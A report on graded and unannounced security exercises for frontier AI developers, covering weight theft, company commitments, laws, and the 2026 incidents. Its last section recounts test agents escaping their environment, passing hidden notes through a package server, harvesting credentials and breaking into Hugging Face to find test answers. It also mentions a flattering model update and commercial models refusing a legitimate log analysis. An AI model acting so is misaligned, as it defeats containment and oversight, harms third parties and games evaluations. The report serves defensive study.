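# Graded and Unannounced Security Exercises for Frontier AI Developers

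## What a security exercise tests, and the terms used

In a security exercise, an organisation rehearses its response to a theft, a break-in or a misuse of its product, so that it can find the faults in that response while they are still easy to fix. Nuclear plants, banks and airports run such exercises routinely. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, can run them too, including a demanding kind in which staff get little or no warning, people from outside the company take part, an evaluator grades the performance, and a critique follows.

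Suppose that a monitoring system at one of these companies raises an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A server that holds the weights of the company's best model is sending an unusual amount of data to an address outside the network. To the engineer on call, it looks as though someone may be stealing the model, or a colleague may have scheduled a backup to a new data centre without mentioning it. The sure way to stop the transfer is to disconnect the server, but it also answers requests from several million people, some of whom work in hospitals. Waiting for certainty could allow a thief to finish copying the model, while disconnecting the server over a backup would cause an unnecessary outage.

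A developer has some time to stop a theft of model weights, but not much. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes and counts this as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice and block. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to leave through a one-gigabit connection and about 13 minutes through a ten-gigabit one. Part of that time goes on finding out who may order equipment to be disconnected or shut down. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to write down which roles have this authority, and notes that leadership may keep the decision on critical services for itself. An exercise can show beforehand whether a call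 at 3 a.m. on a Sunday wakes anyone, and whether that person knows they are allowed to approve the action.

### Why a theft of weights cannot be undone

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described them as massive matrices stored mostly in data centres, with some copies still on researchers' own machines. Nearly all the cost of a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By comparison, RAND estimated at the time that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). To use stolen weights, a thief needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

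A developer cannot disable stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the weights work for whoever holds the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, says that even when developers publish weights on purpose, the weights "cannot be recalled". Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone determined can find another copy or keep their own. A thief would probably not post the file at all, so there would be no public copy to take down.

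The developer also loses the safeguards it had built around the model. As Thiergart pointed out, whoever holds the stolen copy can remove the safety training, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. It can't monitor that use either. The harm may fade somewhat with time, because freely downloadable models keep catching up; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put them less than a year behind the best closed ones. That is a reason to expect a thief to act quickly, but it doesn't give the developer a way to limit the harm.

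The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. With so few known cases, response teams have little past experience to draw on and must rely on rehearsal instead.

Weights are convenient to use in a security exercise because they form a discrete file, and there is a definite moment when that file crosses a boundary. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep in one place and guard, with a developer's know-how, which is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Know-how can leak in a conversation, and a researcher who explains a training method over dinner doesn't set off an alert.

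### Three kinds of event and the steps of a response

Weight theft is one of three kinds of event a developer might rehearse for. Another is serious misuse of a deployed model, where customers use it for something dangerous. The developer still controls the model in this case, so it can do much more in response than it could after a theft. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the available measures, which range from blocking particular users, to limiting how often people can query the model and filtering its output, to shutting it down completely.

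They also work through a hypothetical case. A company raises the number of requests that customers may make per hour. Users build autonomous agents on top of the model, and journalists discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The manager of the security operations centre (the team that watches for trouble round the clock) alerts the company's head of security, and together they restore the old limit. They exempt customers on a list drawn up in advance, such as emergency services. Customers and government agencies hear about the change, and the limit stays for several months while the company traces the culprits. Almost every step depends on something the company settled earlier, such as the list, the plan for this sort of case and the manager's right to escalate. These measures would not help against someone running a stolen copy of the model,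 because they assume that the developer controls access.

The remaining kind is a breach of the developer's systems, whether or not the intruder reaches the weights. The intruder may be anyone from an amateur to a foreign intelligence service, and may want passwords, training data or a chance to tamper with a model. Nelson and colleagues use the definition in US law, under which an incident "actually or imminently" endangers information or the systems that hold it, so a break-in counts even before the intruder takes anything. A breach may turn into a theft within an hour, and a realistic scenario can include that change.

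Incident response is the work of detecting such an event, assessing it, containing it, reporting it and recovering from it. On that Sunday night, detection requires both the alert and an engineer who reads it. Assessment means working out whether a thief or a backup caused the alert. NIST calls any observable occurrence on a system an "event", and it often takes further analysis to establish that an "incident" has occurred. Containment means cutting off the server. Reporting means then telling executives, customers and perhaps the authorities. Recovery comes last and takes longest. Nelson and colleagues observe that organisations once finished it within a day or two and now often need weeks or months.

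Some of this work has no counterpart in an ordinary company. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) mention isolating the servers that run a model, freezing the pipelines that fine-tune it and rolling back to an earlier version known to be safe. They consider model theft and tampering to be largely outside existing response frameworks, and call for both discussions and operational exercises on such scenarios to expose gaps in the plans and settle who may take disruptive action. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the paper's recommendations could enlarge its market. However, the Sunday case independently supports their argument about authority.

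The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines response more narrowly. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In its brief, response begins once someone has identified an incident, and reporting to a government is a separate matter. The wider sense is more useful for exercises, because a team that misses the alert has failed before response in the narrower sense begins. The Forum does have a good reason to separate reporting from response, since a legal duty to report incidents does not give a company the capacity to deal with them.

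### What each kind of exercise can show

In a tabletop exercise, participants sit together and say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. At planned moments, a facilitator gives them injects, which are pieces of scenario information such as an alert or a call from a journalist. A tabletop on the Sunday case might well reveal that two executives each believe the other decides on shutdowns, or that the plan omits the cloud provider. It cannot show whether anyone would answer the phone, and when participants say "we would disconnect the server", the scenario treats the server as disconnected at once. The US Army Corps of Engineers' dam-safety pamphlet *EP 1110-2-13* (1996) says that a tabletop involves little stress and little attention to real time, lacks realism, and is no true test of what the participants can do.

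A drill tests one skill. The company might call everyone on the emergency list on a Saturday night and time how long they take to answer, or have an engineer cancel every access key to a copy of the system. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes drills as narrow, performed in isolation and measured against established standards. That makes them easy to repeat and score. But a company can pass all its drills and still fail in a real incident if the person who answers the phone has never met the person who can cancel the keys.

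In a live exercise, staff carry out the response on real systems or close copies of them. FEMA's doctrine distinguishes functional exercises, in which managers work in real time but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated, from full-scale exercises, in which people and equipment actually move. For an AI developer, the equivalent distinction is between disconnecting a copy of the service and disconnecting the service itself. In either case, the company times the response and learns how long the decision took, where communication was delayed and whether the shutdown command works. The command may also take down more than anyone expected, which is a reason to try it on the copy first.

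All three types of exercise can start with someone handing the staff an alert. A red-team attack, in which people have permission to act as the attacker, can start without one. If the red team is good, the staff may see no alert at all. This makes it the best test of detection, which a tabletop exercise skips. But an attack nobody notices yields no information about containment. To test containment as well, the organisers can give the staff a clue after a while and grade the rest of the response separately.

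### Testing the company and testing the model

These exercises test a developer's security, not what its AI models can do. Developers test models separately, but some of the same terms are used for both. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or impacts, and says that red teams in AI often search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A "red-teamed" model in this sense is one that people have tried to trick into, for example, giving instructions for a weapon. A company could do this flawlessly and still not know whom to call about a security incident outside working hours.

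Penetration testing is closer to a security exercise. Authorised experts or AI systems simulate attacks on a network to find weaknesses and fix them. But a penetration test still tests the network, so it can succeed even when the defenders know all about it and do nothing. A red-team attack in a security exercise tests what the defenders do.

A single event can test both models and companies. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. The incident turned an evaluation of the models into an unplanned test of both companies.

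### Grades, surprise, outsiders and critique

Companies tend to pass their own rehearsals, and a developer that has publicly promised to keep its weights safe has even more reason to conclude that an exercise went well. Grading corrects for this bias. In a graded exercise, an evaluator who observes but takes no part rates the performance against criteria that the organisers fixed beforehand. One criterion might be that a person with the authority to disconnect the server reaches a decision within 20 minutes of the first alert. A team that took 50 minutes would fail that criterion, however sensible its discussion was. Under FEMA's doctrine, facilitators should remind tabletop players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", so that everyone speaks up, and grades discourage this. Grades are probably better suited to live exercises, where evaluators can record what people did, than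 to discussions whose value lies in people admitting what they do not know.

Advance notice distorts the result in a different way. If staff know the date, the best engineer takes the shift, someone checks the phone list, and the head of security stays near a laptop. The evaluator then grades a company that is better prepared than it would be on an ordinary Sunday. An unannounced exercise withholds the date, and often the scenario, from the people under test. It needs a control team, the few insiders who know about the exercise, keep it safe and can stop it. Without one, an engineer who believes the theft is real might shut down a service that hospitals rely on, or call the police. An exercise can also be partly unannounced, with staff told only that it will happen some time that quarter.

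If the same people write the response plan, build the monitoring and invent the scenario, they are likely to overlook the same thing each time. RAND made a related point about security strategy in general, warning that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its organisation. Outside participants can attack, evaluate or play themselves, a role that is easy to undervalue. Nelson and colleagues note that a contract may govern whether a service provider can switch off a customer's services to contain an incident, so a developer that rehearses without its cloud provider may be leaving out a party to that decision.

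The critique is the review after the exercise that records what went wrong and why. In the Army Corps pamphlet, its purpose is to identify lessons and deficiencies in the emergency plan, including the arrangements for notifying people. To ensure the lessons are used, the critique should produce corrective actions, which are changes that each have an owner and a deadline. Under FEMA's doctrine, planners review these actions when they schedule later exercises. If the Sunday exercise shows that the engineer on call had no authority to disconnect anything, a corrective action would assign someone to rewrite the policy by a certain date. "Clarify roles" would not qualify, because it has no owner or deadline. Some months later, another engineer should get the same alert at the same hour.

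## What AI developers have promised and what the law requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy on catastrophic risks from the company's models, included a plan to hold exercises every year, but OpenAI had moved away from that plan by April 2025. Anthropic promised exercises in the May 2025 version of its own policy, but the promise is no longer in the list of commitments where it appeared. Both policies are voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published similar policies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies deal mainly with how capable a model is and which safeguards it needs, and devote far less space to what staff would do in an emergency.

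### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI's 2023 framework listed "safety drills" under accountability, alongside outside audits and access for external researchers. The Safety Advisory Group, a body drawn from across the company, was to call for the drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis", and the team that tracked catastrophic risks was to manage them. The drills were meant to prepare OpenAI for fast-moving emergencies by helping it work out sensible default responses to foreseeable scenarios and build "muscle memory".

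The preparation was also meant to cover how those responses would hold up under the pressures of OpenAI's business and culture. This is a good reason to hold a drill, though companies seldom put it in writing. An engineer may know how to disconnect a server but hesitate because the company earns a large share of its revenue from it. If the executives who would object to the outage take part in the drill, the company can find out how long that hesitation lasts.

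But the wording committed OpenAI to very little. The yearly interval was a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on the advisory group's proposals, and only the board could overrule it. OpenAI did not specify a scenario for the drills or require that they involve outsiders, be graded or have their results published.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sixteen months later. The tenth item in its change log begins "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI explained that it was turning to continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards, which it considered more durable. It may still hold drills, but the framework's accountability section no longer includes them. That section now covers internal transparency, breaches of the policy, public disclosure and several kinds of third-party testing.

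The change has some merit. A yearly drill shows how the company performed on one day. OpenAI noted in the same document that it was releasing models more often than before, so by summer the company might be quite different from the one staff rehearsed for in January. Continuous testing can catch a weakness soon after it appears. But most of the red-teaming OpenAI describes tests safeguards, for example by looking for a prompt that gets the model to help with a weapon, or for a way to open many accounts without detection. This kind of testing gives executives no practice in deciding to withdraw a model that millions of people are using.

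Some of OpenAI's testing comes closer to such an exercise. For models that reach the capability level it calls High, OpenAI requires round-the-clock on-call staff to watch for security incidents, and adversarial tests of its corporate, research and product systems. These tests could also show how well the on-call staff respond, if the organisers let them finish responding and recorded what they did, but OpenAI says the tests are meant to find and fix vulnerabilities.

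The 2025 version also contains something like a grading criterion. OpenAI lists possible ways to check its safeguards against misuse, including the time it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's refusals), the time targets for staff who review suspicious use, and their record of meeting those targets. These are only examples, and OpenAI attached no figures to them. Still, they measure how quickly people respond to real cases, which staff can't prepare for as they could for a scheduled evaluation. They would not help with weight theft, because it doesn't happen routinely enough to measure responses this way.

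The emergency procedure that the drills would have exercised remains in place. If a severe risk develops rapidly, the Safety Advisory Group can fast-track its handling of the risk, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows how quickly the question of a severe risk can arise. In August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, the company concluded one night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, and it told the public the next day.

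New laws have since led OpenAI to write more about incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Reports of trouble may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The safety plan sets out how staff decide whether an event is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then contain it and look for the root cause. The company holds a retrospective afterwards "if needed", so even a real incident does not always lead to a critique. Red teams, penetration testers and auditors check the security controls, but the framework describes no rehearsal of either plan.

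The governance framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the newer document. The governance framework does not restore the drills.

### Anthropic's promise of exercises

Anthropic's promise was firmer. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included, under the heading "Readiness", an internal governance commitment to develop procedures for incident scenarios and to "run exercises to ensure our readiness" for them. It named three scenarios. The first two were a security incident involving model weights and a severe jailbreak or vulnerability in a deployed model, which might force the company to restrict access. In the third, which involves no attacker, the company has to pause a training run because the model has reached a capability threshold.

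Anthropic did not say how often it would hold the exercises, whether staff would know the date, or who would judge the outcome. A single tabletop exercise would probably have satisfied the wording. The policy did call for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic had kept its main procedural commitments. A reviewer could have asked for the date of the last exercise and a list of participants. But the review excluded substantive outcomes, so it would not have covered how well the exercise went.

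The governance section of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, 2026, has eight commitments and no longer includes one on exercises. The eight cover the officer responsible for the policy, briefings for the external trust that helps to oversee the company, staff access to risk reports, reports of noncompliance, employee agreements, internal reviews, the yearly outside review and the procedure for changing the policy. The outside reviewer therefore has no exercise commitment to check in that section.

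Anthropic probably dropped the promise in February 2026, with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The later updates, up to July, dealt with capability thresholds, risk reports and the powers of the trust. Unlike OpenAI's change log, which notes that company's change of mind, Anthropic's does not mention dropping the promise. It refers readers to a separate explanation of the rewrite.

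Anthropic's main reason for the new approach was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Whether or not this justifies withdrawing a promise to pause, it doesn't seem to apply to exercises. A developer can rehearse its response to a theft without slowing its research much, and the rehearsal is just as useful if no competitor holds one.

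The commitment to exercises may survive in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to satisfy California's law on frontier AI. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, it said that the framework covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The announcement does not mention rehearsals. In it, Anthropic praised the California law for ensuring that companies cannot quietly abandon their commitments. That protection does not cover the voluntary policy, which contained the promise of exercises, and Anthropic rewrote the policy about two months later.

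The current policy has other measures that would help against theft. Anthropic plans research projects on unusually strong security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and to have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. An engineer could use such logs at 3 a.m. to see that a transfer of weights is not a backup, but would still need to know who can authorise a shutdown.

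### What companies report about live drills

For most other developers, the best public evidence is a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and sends them a survey. One question asks which elements of an emergency response capability they have in place. The options include:

- the ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year;
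- the ability to restrict particular functions, such as web browsing, also tested in the past year;
- at least one full live emergency response drill or simulation in the past 12 months;
- a written plan with a threshold for starting the response, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week;
- a 24-hour channel to the relevant government agencies for each area of risk.

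The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that Z.ai, a Chinese company, claimed every element on the list and was the only developer to report a live drill. Both were true again in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The two surveys were well under a year apart, so Z.ai could have been reporting the same drill both times.

Z.ai's answer is weak evidence that it held a live drill. The option it chose combines a "drill" and a "simulation", and a company can choose it without explaining who took part, whether they knew the date or what went wrong. Z.ai has published no safety framework that outsiders could compare with the claim. The seven experts who graded the companies for the 2026 index gave it a D minus overall, although the index credits it with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents. If its answer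 is accurate, Z.ai is the only company known to have held a live drill, but it discloses little else about how it manages risk.

OpenAI chose "Other" in 2026 and wrote a long reply. It has formal plans, thresholds for escalation, people on call and the means to withdraw a model globally, which it once used after finding that an update to GPT-4o was too flattering to users. That withdrawal is in some ways better evidence than a drill, because it involved a real service and real customers. But it tested OpenAI's response to a fault in a product it controlled, not to a theft. OpenAI did not mention a drill in its reply. Anthropic also chose "Other" and referred the institute to its policy, its compliance framework and its transparency pages, without saying whether it had held a drill.

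The published survey shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta, though both companies answered others. A blank does not prove much, particularly because the tables contain at least one error, a reply about Google's 3.1 Pro model that also appears in OpenAI's column. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented every policy and process in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the text the institute quotes from that framework, the company aims to share information with the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This aim covers what the company would tell a government, but does not show whether its staff have practised anything.

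Even less information is available about xAI. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in July 2025, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not, according to the institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). In 2026 those three replied and xAI did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four of nine companies that did not reply. In its 2025 review, the institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at xAI, Meta or the three companies with the highest grades.

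No frontier AI developer, including Z.ai, has published the result of a response exercise or details such as the scenario, how long a decision took, the grade or the faults found. Developers do write publicly about real failures, as OpenAI did after the flattering update. An account of an exercise could likewise give the date, the type of scenario and the number of corrective actions, while leaving out technical details that would help a thief.

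### What the rules require

California, New York and the European Union require developers to write down how they manage serious risks and to report serious incidents, but none requires them to run security exercises. The table also includes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

| | Response plan | Rehearsal | Outside test | Publication |
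|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer must describe how it responds to critical safety incidents | Not required | Developer must describe its use of third parties; no security test prescribed | Safety framework and reports on new models |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Written safety protocols | Not required | Not required | Information about the protocols |
| EU Code of Practice | Processes for tracking and reporting serious incidents | Not required | Outside evaluation of models; red-teaming of security | Summaries where necessary |
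| White House Accord | Internal safety teams; no plan among the announced terms | Not among the announced terms | Outside auditors | Not among the announced terms |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, SB 53 also requires companies to report such incidents to the state within 15 days and imposes financial penalties on those that do not keep the commitments in their frameworks.

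That penalty matters for exercises because each developer largely decides what its framework contains. If a company's framework says it will hold a live exercise every year and the company skips one, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company whose framework doesn't mention exercises isn't required to hold any. The legal force of a promise therefore depends on which document contains it. OpenAI has designated its governance framework as the document that satisfies SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework, where the drills first appeared, describes practices that may go beyond the law.

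Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that confirmed a theft would not have to report it to California for that reason alone. The duty might arise months later, when someone used the stolen model to hurt people, and a warning would then be of little use to anyone preparing for the harm.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. According to the governor's office at the signing, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and tell the state about an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Reporting on such a short deadline is worth practising, because the people writing the report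 will still be trying to contain the incident.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattack and to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 but must still comply with the Act. Under the reporting rules, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, a company files an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and allows five days for the initial report, even if no one has been harmed.

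An incident report under the Code must include a timeline, the harm caused, the chain of events, the model's role in them, a root cause analysis and the corrective actions. A critique after an exercise produces nearly the same information. The Code requires signatories to carry out this structured review after a real incident, but lets them decide whether to learn the same things earlier from a simulated one. A company that had to fill in such a report during an exercise would soon find out whether it can build a timeline from its logs.

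The Code is more demanding about security. Signatories must protect unreleased weights with measures such as encryption and limits on staff access, and the Code's security appendix includes red-teaming. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt to the Code and SB 53, notes that these security duties apply only to models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model inferior to a free one. METR's draft also has a heading for "serious incident response readiness", which would be an obvious place for a developer to commit to exercises.

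The White House Accord has the nearest deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An incident response plan is an internal control in the ordinary sense, so the standards could require evidence that it works, and the record of a graded exercise would be good evidence. Outside assessors already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and they or the new auditors could observe an exercise. The announced terms do not require graded exercises, and the Accord remains voluntary.

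Congress has not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause to others.

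These provisions are mostly about whether a model is safe to release. A regulator that can block a model could also require its developer to show how it handles a simulated theft, and evaluators on the premises would be well placed to watch. For now, the bills' main provisions only leave that possibility open. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

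### Proposals for drills

The published proposals for AI emergency drills are few and short. OpenAI's 2023 paragraph is still the clearest statement by a developer of why drills are worth holding, and it is the only company commitment with a set interval between drills. The call by Gekker and colleagues for operational exercises on model theft and tampering most closely fits the Sunday case.

The Future of Life Institute's survey is in effect also a proposal. By asking companies whether they have run a full live drill in the past 12 months, the Institute sets a yearly standard and lets readers see which companies claim to meet it. The other items on its list are sensible too, since a rollback that nobody has tested within a year may fail, and a named incident commander removes one source of delay. But a company can truthfully answer yes to the drill question even if staff knew about the drill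 a month ahead, no outsiders were present and nobody graded it. Four short follow-up questions about notice, outside participants, grading and corrective actions would make the answer much more informative, and would take companies a few minutes to complete.

A developer could commit itself to yearly drills without new federal legislation by including OpenAI's sentence about them, without the word "recommended", in the framework it publishes under SB 53. It could later drop the commitment, but California requires it to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

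## What the security incidents of 2026 showed about detection and response

No frontier AI developer has published the result of a response exercise, but several had real incidents in 2026, and two of them released enough dates to show how their staff responded. In each case, an AI model under test got onto the internet and broke into another organisation's systems. Like an exercise on weight theft, these incidents tested whether staff would notice an intrusion and how long they would take to stop it, although none was a theft of weights. The table gives the main dates for OpenAI, Hugging Face (which OpenAI's models broke into) and the first three cases Anthropic disclosed.

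| | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access began | May 26 | July 11 | April |
| Staff first noticed something | Around May 26 | About July 13 | July 23 |
| Activity stopped | From July 19 | July 13 | Runs had already ended; Anthropic halted similar tests on July 23 |
| First notice to victims or police | July 20 | By July 16 | July 27 |
| First public statement | July 21 | July 16 | July 30 |

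### Three weekend alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents on long tasks, in a test environment without direct internet access. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says the trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. By May 26, some had used that server to get online. An internal team saw the notes and some of the forbidden internet access at about that time, but OpenAI does not say how the team responded.

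A monitoring tool raised an alert a month later, on Saturday, June 27. Responders traced it to agents in a test called ExploitGym, which were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. They had found the cause but still made the wrong decision, probably because hacking is expected in a hacking test. Staff could similarly explain away a transfer of weights as a forgotten backup. An exercise with a single inject, an alert from a test that has spread too far, could have shown OpenAI what its on-call staff considered a reason to stop.

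The next alert came on Sunday, July 5, after the agents overloaded and crashed the server. This time responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker of the software. The repair was quick, but the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Responders had fixed one flaw, but the agents that found it kept looking for others and were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8.

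About 1,200 agents used a new message board between July 7 and 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research. By July 11, some of them were inside Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's third alert sounded on Sunday, July 19, at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and similar secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems and took full control of a machine outside their test environment. One agent also solved its assigned puzzle three minutes before the shutdown began.

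Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected any of this with Hugging Face, which had announced on July 16 that an unknown AI agent had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the companies found the connection on July 20. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server. If Hugging Face's investigators had noticed that name by July 17, a question about it that day might have revealed the connection three days earlier.

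OpenAI took longer to stop the model everywhere than to stop the test. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on the family of research models mainly responsible was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model at issue, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A company could check whether it has a complete list of the places where a model runs by asking staff, in an exercise, to halt that model everywhere.

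OpenAI's monitors now read the agents' written reasoning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27, when staff looked at a real problem and let the activity continue. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company and to end them automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

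OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That calculation is about the software, so it cannot show whether a tired engineer would pause an expensive test on a Sunday morning. OpenAI's plan includes regular automated attacks on its own controls and a clearer statement of who may stop what, but no exercise for the people who would get the page. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents in training and testing.

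### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face had less warning and acted faster. The agents first extracted secrets from its production systems early on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action came a little under two and a half days later, on the afternoon of Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut their network access. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions, which starts on July 9 because it includes preparations on other companies' machines.

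Even so, two and a half days was too long. By OpenAI's account, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrative control in several groups of servers. Hugging Face's tools had produced signals during the attack, but according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, nobody had raised their priority as they should have, so nobody connected them in time. An AI system that sorts alerts eventually did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company has improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Presumably it did not before, and a simulated alert on a Saturday could have exposed that weakness at almost no cost.

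The responders needed AI to make sense of thousands of recorded commands, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the work because an attacker might submit the same material. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that it could run on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen passwords to an outside company. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

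Thorough log analysis mattered because, as noze reports, a simple search recovered only a quarter of the secrets that a fuller decoding found. A team that relied on the simple search would have left most of the stolen credentials working. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model that they can run themselves before an incident. Defenders could also give the model realistic attack logs during an exercise, which would show within an afternoon whether it refuses to analyze them. Frontier AI developers can lift the safeguards on their own models, but investigators will want a different model if the suspected intruder is the developer's own, as it was at OpenAI.

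Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Hugging Face and OpenAI made their public statements five days apart. By then, the suspect in the criminal complaint was a company helping with the investigation. Schneier asked why the authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under the US computer crime law. In late July, Forlini was still unsure exactly when the FBI had learned of the intrusion. Few exercise scenarios include an attacker that turns out to be a business partner's software, though this would give lawyers and communications staff a lot of work.

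The damage was light. The agents took the contents of five datasets related to the test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. This was only partly due to the defenders. The agents were looking for test answers, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Forlini that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud provider only as a simulation. A thief or saboteur with the same access for the same weekend could have done far more damage.

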